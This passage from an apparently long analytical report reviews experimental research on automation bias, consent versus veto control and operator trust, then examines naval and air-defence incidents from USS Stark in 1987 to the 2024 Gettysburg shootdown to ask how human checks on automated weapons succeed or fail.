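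A second experiment in the project changed how users activated the device and how it displayed its answer. Both changes affected trust but generally not reliance. A navy that redesigns a console and finds that operators trust it more shouldn't assume they will use it differently.

The project also tested 28 Canadian reservists, who patrolled a simulated village and reported hostile soldiers. In rounds where the instructions warned of a general threat, the reservists reported more hostile contacts but were not significantly better at spotting real ones. They also mistook slightly more friendly and neutral people for enemies, though this result was marginal.

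A captain who receives an intelligence warning may lower the software's cut-off. The same warning may lead the operator to call a contact hostile on less evidence. The human check would then weaken just as the software began to raise more false alarms.

### Approval against veto

Few experiments compare consent and veto directly. In 2002, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper had 12 people supervise one, two or four simulated drones searching for targets. The operators worked under manual control, consent and veto. The software's advice was always correct for half of them and 95% correct for the rest, and the researchers didn't tell them which they had.

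People performed clearly better on some measures under consent than under manual control or veto. The effects of consent on workload, awareness and trust depended on the number of drones and the reliability of the advice, so neither consent nor veto was trusted more in every case. The experiment is a reason to prefer consent for attacks that can wait, such as a USV's attack on a ship. It provides little evidence about a missile raid, because it involved only twelve people with at most four drones.

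Requiring an operator's consent must eventually fail if the requests come too quickly. Cummings and Guerlain tested 42 US Navy personnel in 2007 on redirecting 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight while they also did other tasks. Performance and awareness fell significantly at 16 missiles. The results suggested that performance deteriorates once a person is busy more than about 70% of the time. The study didn't compare consent with veto, but the 70% figure gives a rough way to estimate how many requests an operator can handle.

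If each flag in the invented example takes 10 seconds to judge, an operator who spends 70% of the time judging flags needs about seven minutes for the low cut-off's 30 flags and less than three for the high cut-off's 11. The operator could easily handle either number over an eight-hour watch, but only the high cut-off leaves enough time for consent in a five-minute raid.

Operators can also approve the wrong action when they receive few requests. In 2001, Olson and Sarter had 30 airline pilots fly simulated descents. The automation sometimes proposed actions that conflicted with the pilots' goals or with air traffic control's instructions. The pilots often didn't notice the conflict and let the automation proceed, especially when they had little time. They were most likely to miss a conflict when the automation did more than they expected.

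These were professionals using a familiar kind of equipment. A naval operator could make a similar mistake by approving one engagement without noticing that the approval also releases a weapon against a second contact, so requiring consent helps only to the extent that operators understand what they are approving.

### West Point cadets and the public

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports one of the few tests of automation bias in people training to be officers. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point had 10 or 7 seconds per picture to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. An AI system or a human analyst then usually offered advice, which was sometimes wrong, and the cadets could change their answer.

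Horowitz and Kahn had given the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022. The researchers compared the cadets with the 702 of those adults who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the easier rounds, and the public did so in 9.0%. Those percentages seem to include rounds in which the AI's advice was right. Looking only at rounds with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences such as age and skill, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%.

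Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice at nearly the same rate, 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public, and treat this as algorithm aversion. These figures are doubtful. They say they counted only advice that contradicted a person's first answer, but their total of 516 rounds for the cadets is almost exactly the number expected from all the easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44% = 519). The "rejections" therefore probably include many rounds in which cadets were already right and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues do acknowledge that they can't distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

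The cadets changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5%) than when they said that testing was still under way (4.6%). The public changed theirs about equally often in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as better calibration. However, they had randomised whether the advice was correct, so the description did not indicate how accurate the adviser was in this task. The result shows that cadets pay attention to claims about testing, which is useful only if the claims are true.

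The cadets may have done better because of their training, or because they knew more about AI, were better at the practice task (77% correct against 52%) or took the test three years later. The experiment also couldn't measure whether people fail to act when a machine raises no alarm, so the cadets' good results are more relevant to consent than to veto.

### Does keeping some control make people delegate more?

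If commanders dislike giving up control, letting them keep a little might make them more willing to use an automatic mode. The best-known evidence comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who in 2018 published experiments on forecasting students' test scores. Participants could use a statistical model's forecasts or their own, and earned more for accuracy. About a third chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with about three-quarters when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentile points. Participants who could adjust the forecasts also did better, because they relied more often on the model, which was imperfect but more accurate than they were.

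How much people could adjust the model made little difference to whether they chose it. In another of the experiments, about 70% chose the model when they could adjust it, whether the limit was 2, 5 or 10 points, compared with just under half when they couldn't change it.

Later studies have mostly confirmed the effect. Gubaydullina and colleagues reproduced it in 2022 and found that influence over the model's inputs helped much less than influence over its output. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) mostly confirmed it with online participants, although they had some difficulty reproducing the original results. In their study, people were more willing to use an algorithm if they could choose which one to train, but not if they could change its inputs. Control over both the process and the result was no better than control over one.

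By analogy, a captain might be more willing to activate Auto-Special because the crew can abort a missile than because the captain approved the doctrine statements. The comparison is loose, because a doctrine statement determines what the weapon does much more directly than an input to a forecasting model determines the forecast, and because a mistake with the weapon can kill people, unlike a bad forecast of a test score.

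The amount of control has only a small effect, which is worrying for weapons. If people want some control but don't much mind how little, a three-second veto could make commanders almost as willing to delegate as a thirty-second one, while preventing far fewer wrong engagements. A navy should therefore measure how often operators stop bad shots, rather than treat commanders' comfort with a veto as evidence that it works.

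### Too many requests or too few

Giving the operator more control usually means asking them to approve more requests. If nearly every request is sound, approving becomes a habit. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found a related problem in 2005 when they had volunteers search cluttered images, like those from a baggage scanner, for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. An operator who has approved 99 correct requests may be similarly likely to miss an error in the hundredth.

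Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found in 1993 that consistent automation can have the same effect. Volunteers did a flight task while software monitored the engines and occasionally missed a fault. The volunteers detected about a third of the missed faults when the software's reliability stayed constant, compared with 82% when it kept changing. Steady performance is normally desirable in a weapon, but it may also lead the crew to stop checking.

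A threshold that rarely requires the operator to intervene creates a different problem, inattention. *What factors may influence decision-making* (2022), a review of research relevant to uncrewed ships, warns that an operator supervising a ship in open water can become bored and lose track of events, then need time to catch up in an emergency. The review used a drone accident as its case study because its authors knew of no accident involving an autonomous ship.

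Eriksson and Stanton measured the delay in 2017 with 26 people in a driving simulator. When an automated car prompted them to take over in an ordinary situation, they took from about 2 to 26 seconds. Some therefore took longer than the 10 seconds the crew had to decide in the earlier calculation for the faster missile.

Neither finding transfers exactly to a warship. Wohleber et al. (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, point out that operators of several drones switch between tasks with help from automation, unlike people in a standard test of sustained attention. Switching might keep a watch officer alert or delay the officer's response to a critical request from the system.

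A moderate number of requests wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the share that should be refused also matters. Operators learn to doubt every request if two in three are false, and to approve every request if only one in a hundred is. Airports deal with rare threats by inserting fake ones into scanner images and recording whether screeners notice. A navy could do the same with simulated contacts while a physical switch prevents the weapons from firing. The exercises would show which operators approve by reflex and give them practice at refusing.

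### How trust falls and recovers

People often lose confidence in a machine faster than its record justifies. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched a forecasting model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform a human. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson also found in 2006 that errors on targets people could easily identify undermined trust more than errors on difficult ones. If a USV mislabels an obvious trawler, its commander may conclude that it can't be trusted to identify missile boats either, although mistakes with the two kinds of vessel may have different causes.

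Trust can recover with use. In 1992, Lee and Moray had volunteers run a simulated juice-pasteurising plant with a faulty pump. The volunteers' trust fell when the fault appeared, then gradually rose again even while the fault continued, as they learned to compensate for it. Crews may likewise regain trust after faults they can observe and work around, but a rare wrong engagement doesn't give them that chance to learn.

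Trust also recovers only if people keep using the machine. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) describe a loop in which people who don't rely on a system see less of what it can do, so their trust has little chance to grow. A captain who switches off an automatic mode after one false alarm may never learn that it would have handled the next hundred contacts correctly.

Running the mode with the weapons disabled, as Aegis crews do when they test doctrine statements, would break this loop. But one ship's experience can't establish that a serious error is rare. If 1,000 harmless contacts pass without a false flag, the true rate of false flags could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. That is higher than the rate at the high cut-off in the invented example, so captains would need shared records like the repository in the Senate committee's draft.

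### Which remedies work?

**Stating the system's reliability** has the most direct support, because students in the combat-identification experiment fired more appropriately once they knew it. Operators need to know what share of flags is likely to be false in the waters they are in. At the low cut-off, a navy could truthfully tell them that the system detects 99% of threats, but that figure would not prepare them for two out of every three flags being false.

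The display also affects how people use the device. In the Canadian project's third experiment, people distinguished targets better when a graphic faded as the device became less reliable. They relied on the device more appropriately when the same part of the display showed both its answer and its reliability. An operator with ten seconds shouldn't have to look in another window to see how reliable the device is.

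Explaining errors restores trust but may restore too much of it. Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) had students look for camouflaged soldiers in photographs with help from an automated detector. After seeing it make mistakes, the students distrusted even a reliable detector, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation raised trust and reliance whether or not the detector was reliable. A crew given a contractor's plausible explanation for a false alarm could therefore switch a bad system back on. The crew should see new test results as well as the explanation.

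**Training with failures** seems better suited to preventing blind approval. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 participants manage a simulated process plant with an automated adviser. Those who had experienced its failures during training checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had only heard that it could fail, but they were still at risk of following false advice. Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2007 that people also missed fewer rare targets after short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback. On a ship, that might mean starting a watch with ten minutes of simulated contacts, including several wrong recommendations, and showing the correct answers immediately afterwards.

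## What happened when naval commanders trusted too little or too much

When a warship is hit or fires on the wrong target, investigators reconstruct what the crew did, sometimes second by second. Their reports show how crews relied on weapons and combat systems but rarely record how much a captain trusted the equipment, so readers mostly have to infer trust from behaviour.

### USS Stark, 1987

On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi fighter fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate *Stark* in the Persian Gulf, apparently mistaking it for an Iranian ship. Both hit, killing 37 sailors. The ship never fired a weapon or launched a decoy. Its Phalanx gun stayed on standby throughout the attack, according to the formal investigation, which the US Navy (2018) released in redacted form.

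| Local time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20:50 | The sailor who operates the Phalanx console leaves for the toilet without telling the officer in charge |
| 21:01 | The ship's radar picks up the jet, which another ship has been reporting for some time |
| 21:03 | With the jet 80 km away, a petty officer asks to warn it by radio, and the tactical action officer replies, "No, wait" |
| 21:05 | The jet turns towards the ship at 60 km, and nobody notices |
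| 21:07 | The jet fires its first missile; the tactical action officer notices the turn and has someone call the captain, who can't be found |
| 21:08 | The jet fires its second missile as the ship sends its first warning |
| 21:09 | A lookout reports a missile, but the report doesn't reach the tactical action officer; both missiles hit |

The crew had eight minutes from radar contact to impact, and about four after the jet turned. They spent much of that time collecting data for a routine report because they assumed the jet would fly past. Intelligence briefings had warned them of indiscriminate attacks, and the rules of engagement gave them the authority to prepare the ship's defences: "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack."

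The captain, Glenn Brindel, gave a reason for avoiding automatic fire. He said the gun was normally in manual mode because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that weren't hostile, as the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says* reported. That is a reasonable concern near civilian air routes, but it doesn't explain why the gun was on standby. An unnamed official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* said that in manual the gun wouldn't have fired but should have sounded an alarm. (A timeline in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* has the crew putting the gun on standby only at about 21:08, which conflicts with the investigators' finding.)

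Automatic mode might not have saved the ship either. The missiles came from 30 degrees off the port bow, and the gun on this class of frigate sits near the stern, where the superstructure blocks its view forward. The crew never turned the ship to give the gun a clear shot. The gun had also failed one of its tests intermittently because of a badly connected wire, and the crew hadn't fired it for practice since March. They wrongly believed they could fire it only in an approved gunnery area.

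Brindel later blamed faulty radar and electronics. But the Navy's board concluded that he had let the ship's readiness against air attack "disintegrate", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Skipper Blames Faulty Radar*. The board recommended courts-martial for Brindel and the tactical action officer. After both accepted responsibility, the Navy reprimanded them instead, and they left the service.

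The evidence only partly supports the common use of *Stark* as an example of too little trust in an automatic weapon. Brindel distrusted automatic mode around harmless aircraft. But the officers on watch mainly trusted the Iraqi pilot, so they would probably have had little reason to switch the gun on even if they had thought it flawless.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

After the attack on *Stark*, American commanders in the Gulf received revised rules of engagement, which emphasised that they did not have to be shot at before responding. On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from a joint civilian and military airfield. Seven minutes later, the cruiser shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard.

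The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) shows that people controlled the shot. The captain, Will Rogers, asked his superior for permission to fire if the aircraft came within 37 kilometres. When it did, he waited, because the ship had detected no radar signals from it. He later turned the firing key, and the missile operator had the order confirmed verbally before pressing the final button. The ship's only working Phalanx was in automatic mode with "hold fire" on.

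Aegis recorded its data on tape, which let investigators compare it with what the crew reported.

| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Identity signal | A code in a mode that civilian aircraft use, throughout the flight | A military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Altitude just before firing | About 3,900 metres and climbing | Descending; 2,400 metres in the ship's later report |
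| Speed just before firing | About 385 knots | 445 knots in the ship's later report |
| Route | Inside the airway, about 6 km from its centre | Veering into an attack position |

The mistaken identity probably began with an operator's handling of a separate indicator for IFF replies. The operator selected the airliner as it left the airfield, but the area the indicator was querying did not move with the plane and stayed around the airfield for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far, so the indicator could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The operator announced an F-14, and most of the team accepted that.

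The altitude error is harder to explain. When the airliner was within about 28 kilometres, the sailor coordinating the air picture began calling out that it was descending, although the console showed it climbing. Navy medical specialists thought stress had led him to fit the data to the attack he expected, an error they called "scenario fulfillment". The officer advising Rogers on air threats could have checked the altitude on the console in front of him, but he relied on the reports, testifying that he "had no reason to doubt them".

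Some later analysts suspect a different cause, confusion over track numbers. Aegis first gave the airliner the track number 4474, then changed it to 4131. The tapes show that about four minutes later, 4474 belonged to an aircraft some 200 kilometres away. Someone who asked about the old number could have received the wrong aircraft's data. The investigators concluded that the data link had not mixed up two aircraft, but people using the old number could still have done so.

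The crew followed one misleading indicator but disregarded the main system's correct data, and they trusted their colleagues more than either, so this was not a simple case of automation bias. The investigators concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. Work attributes the disaster to cognitive overload and suggests that better automatic processing of the data might have prevented it. The large screens that Rogers watched couldn't show altitude in real time, which supports that view.

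Rogers also had only about three minutes and 40 seconds between first learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. During that time, one of the ship's two main guns jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots threw books and loose equipment across the control room. A crew member called out that the contact might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge this but continued to treat the contact as a threat.

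Even if the aircraft had been an F-14, that would not have shown it was attacking. US ships had challenged seven Iranian F-14s by radio in the previous month, and the last confirmed Iranian air attack on shipping had been in February. The captain of the frigate *Sides*, about 33 kilometres away, judged that the same aircraft was not a threat after considering its course, its lack of radar signals, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, and past experience. But his decision was easier because the aircraft was heading towards *Vincennes*, not his ship.

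Whether automatic fire would have spared the airliner depends on the firing rule. The hypothetical doctrine statement in the section on warships applied only to contacts below 100 metres closing at more than 250 metres per second. The airliner was far higher and flying at about 200 metres per second, so Aegis would not have fired. Under a looser rule covering any closing aircraft that gave no friendly IFF reply, Aegis would have fired on it.

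The investigating admiral, William Fogarty, recommended adding altitude to the large screens, making the IFF indicator follow the selected contact, and training crews with simulated airliners. He also wanted the air-warfare adviser freed from radio duties, but he recommended no change to the rules of engagement. The regional commander censured the adviser for failing to verify what he told Rogers, but the defense secretary had the censure withdrawn.

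### USS Jarrett, 1991

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraq fired Silkworm missiles towards the battleship *Missouri*. *Missouri* launched chaff, clouds of metallic strips that mislead a missile's radar. The frigate *Jarrett*, two to three miles away, had its Phalanx gun in automatic mode. The gun locked on to the chaff and fired, and four rounds hit *Missouri*. The British destroyer *Gloucester* shot down a Silkworm with missiles.

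The best-known official account is a few lines in a Pentagon report on depleted uranium, which the gun's rounds contained. It reports no injuries. It doesn't record who chose automatic mode, what *Jarrett*'s operators saw, whether they had time to stop the gun, or what the Navy changed afterwards. The incident therefore shows what an automatic gun can do, but provides almost no evidence about commanders' trust.

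Automatic mode was a defensible choice with a missile in the air. The failure was that the gun could fire at a target with a friendly ship behind it. Blocking fire towards *Missouri* would have prevented the hits, but it would also have left a gap in *Jarrett*'s defences that moved whenever either ship turned.

The danger was already known from an exercise in October 1989, when a Phalanx on the American ship *El Paso* fired at a target drone and hit the bridge of *Iwo Jima*, killing an officer.

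### Patriot and Aegis

The Army's Patriot air defence system killed three friendly airmen in two incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The incidents involved different forms of human control.

On 23 March, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. The British inquiry found that the software had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars, because its criteria were too broad. The jet's IFF gave no reply, probably because of a fault. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have corrected itself as the jet's path changed. It also noted that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

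On 2 April, another Patriot battery killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying an F/A-18. As Scharre recounts in *Army of None*, the system had displayed a ballistic missile that didn't exist. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. The crew didn't realize that, with the system in automatic mode, this step would also let it fire.

The incidents also affected other people's trust. Between the two shootings, an American F-16's instruments indicated that a radar had locked on to the jet. The pilot fired a missile at the source, which turned out to be a Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt.

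John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had long worked on Patriot, studied its crews after the war. In a 2017 report he criticised their unquestioning trust in the system and argued that people are poor at supervising automation and intervening when it fails. He thought a crew without enough expertise turns a supervised weapon into a fully automatic one, whatever its official mode. He proposed reconsidering how much Patriot should do automatically and training crews to understand it more deeply, not just follow drills.

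In a 2024 study of automation bias, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared Patriot with Aegis. Both can engage targets automatically, but CSET found that the Army had relied more on Patriot's automation while the Navy kept people more closely involved with Aegis. It concluded that an organisation's doctrine and training can affect automation bias even when the technology is similar. That fits the differences described earlier, such as Aegis captains approving their own doctrine statements and controlling a firing key.

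The comparison doesn't show that Navy practice is safer. Patriot batteries in 2003 operated beneath tens of thousands of allied flights while guarding against very few Iraqi missiles, so even a low error rate could kill friendly crews. An Aegis ship in the open Pacific rarely faces such traffic. The Navy's close human involvement didn't prevent the shootdown of Flight 655, and a month after CSET published its study, an Aegis cruiser shot down an American jet.

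### USS Gettysburg and the Red Sea, 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman*. The crew of the first jet ejected just before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. The cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which describes the Navy's investigation.

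Equipment had been failing for weeks. Link 16, the data network through which ships and jets share their positions, had deteriorated and went down for about three hours that evening, but it was back more than two hours before the shooting. Identification friend or foe (IFF) had also failed repeatedly, and the strike group had done little about it.

Procedures failed too. That night's air defence plan hadn't been fully approved and hadn't reached every unit. When the Houthis, the Yemeni force attacking ships in the area, responded to American strikes sooner than expected, commanders reassigned some attacking jets to air defence. Justin Hodges, captain of the cruiser *Gettysburg*, was surprised enough to call his superiors. The cruiser and the carrier had spent nearly 60% of their time at sea apart, and one strike group official said that a joint training period had lasted only two days.

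Crew members aboard *Gettysburg* misjudged the situation when they treated the resulting picture as complete. Those tracking aircraft believed that every friendly jet had landed. They labelled the two jets "unknown", and someone identified at least one contact as an anti-ship missile. The investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. They found that Hodges had a poor grasp of the situation and his team couldn't help him regain it. His decision to fire was neither "reasonable" nor "prudent" given the information he had, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025).

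These failures compounded one another, because a missing IFF reply means little when IFF is unreliable. Suppose that one in ten unidentified contacts is a missile. If friendly jets fail to reply only 1% of the time, a contact that doesn't reply has about a 92% chance of being a missile. If they fail to reply half the time, the chance falls to 18%. With the earlier cut-off of 80%, the ship should fire in the first case and hold fire in the second, although the screen looks the same in both.

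While the shooting was still under way, someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us," but the battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. A faster order might not have saved the first jet, because the cruiser had fired both missiles within about a minute, but it could have protected the others. A human veto works only if someone is willing to use it, and U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser among the causes, along with too little integrated training and poor cohesion across the group.

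The Navy relieved Hodges the following month. The investigating admiral recommended sending the report to dozens of units so that they could change their practices, but the public version omits many of its conclusions. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, wrote that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up across the strike group. Meanwhile, aircrew had described the incident to squadron mates, and their accounts reached social media. Investigators found that the aircrew were upset because they saw no action to prevent another shooting. Anyone who relies on a ship's air defences must also trust the ship not to shoot at them, a risk that surveys of commanders do not cover.

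Earlier in this campaign, in February 2024, the German frigate *Hessen* had also fired at a friendly aircraft. It launched two missiles at a drone it couldn't identify, which turned out to be American. Both missiles failed, so the drone survived. These incidents are a small part of the campaign's defensive record. The Houthis tried to attack US Navy forces more than 200 times between October 2023 and the *Gettysburg* shooting.

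#### How crews chose their modes

Published accounts of the *Gettysburg* investigation include the captain's decision to fire but not the mode Aegis was in. Officers describing the Red Sea fighting likewise focus on how little time they had, rather than on which doctrine statements were active. The campaign therefore provides little public evidence that combat made captains more willing to use automatic fire.

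Older evidence is also thin. Brindel said he avoided automatic mode because of harmless aircraft. The crew of *Vincennes* had their gun in automatic but held its fire, while the crew of *Jarrett* let theirs shoot. The public version of the *Vincennes* report omits the section on which doctrine statements the crew had entered.

Montgomery says that requiring an operator's permission is standard procedure, and traces it to a peacetime Navy used to "disciplined restraint". This was the nickname for the naval rules of engagement in the Gulf region from 2008 to 2011, which Montgomery served under on an aircraft carrier while Iranian speedboats made threatening approaches. Because an accidental shot could start a war, a captain's choice of manual control under such a policy is weak evidence that the captain distrusts automation.

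### What the incidents can prove

The table considers whether a different arrangement would have produced a better result.

| Incident | Who or what released the shot | Would automatic fire have done better? | Would another human check have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Stark* | Nobody fired | Possibly, with a working gun and a clear view | Yes, if it had caught the jet's turn |
| *Vincennes* | The captain | Yes under a narrow rule, no under a loose one | Yes, if somebody had read the altitude |
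| *Jarrett* | The gun | It was already automatic | Perhaps, if there was time |
| Patriot, Tornado | The crew | Probably not, because the software had misclassified the jet | Yes, if it had delayed the shot |
| Patriot, F/A-18 | The software | It was already automatic | Yes, if the crew had known the launch needed stopping |
| *Gettysburg* | The captain | Unclear, because the mode and rules aren't public | Yes, if the checker knew which jets were still flying |

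The last column makes extra human checks look better than they are, because hindsight makes it easy to imagine a checker who asks exactly the right question. Humans had already consented to three of the five wrong engagements. A real check would also delay every correct shot, and those delays could cause missed threats that don't appear in the table.

That count doesn't show that consent is more dangerous than automatic fire either. If a fleet had three wrong engagements in 10,000 hours under consent and one in 100 hours in automatic mode, consent would account for more of the accidents, but the hourly rate would be about 33 times as high in automatic mode. Even that comparison would be unfair if crews used automatic mode only during heavy attacks. No navy publishes the data on hours, threats and traffic needed for a proper comparison.

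Investigators also see a biased selection of events. They examine a ship that shoots down an airliner, but they don't usually examine one that holds fire because a sailor rechecks an altitude. A correct automatic shot may get only a brief mention in a press release. Missed threats are even harder to find, because a hostile aircraft that turns away without attacking may look harmless in the records.

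The investigations also don't measure trust well. On *Vincennes*, Rogers expressed great confidence in his officers, but that doesn't show how much he trusted Aegis. Witnesses also misremembered basic facts. One recalled the screen showing the airliner at 2,400 metres before the missile struck, but it passed that height 33 seconds after the strike, as it fell. Witnesses' later accounts of how far they trusted the system deserve at least as much caution as their memory of such facts.

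The *Stark* and *Vincennes* incidents suggest that correcting one error too hard can lead to the opposite error. Fogarty listed the memory of *Stark* among the factors in Rogers's decision, and the revised rules had stressed the duty to defend the ship. This doesn't prove that *Stark* caused the later shooting, since Rogers also faced gunboats, intelligence warnings and false reports. But a navy that changes its threshold after missing a threat or engaging the wrong target should check whether the new threshold makes the opposite error more likely.
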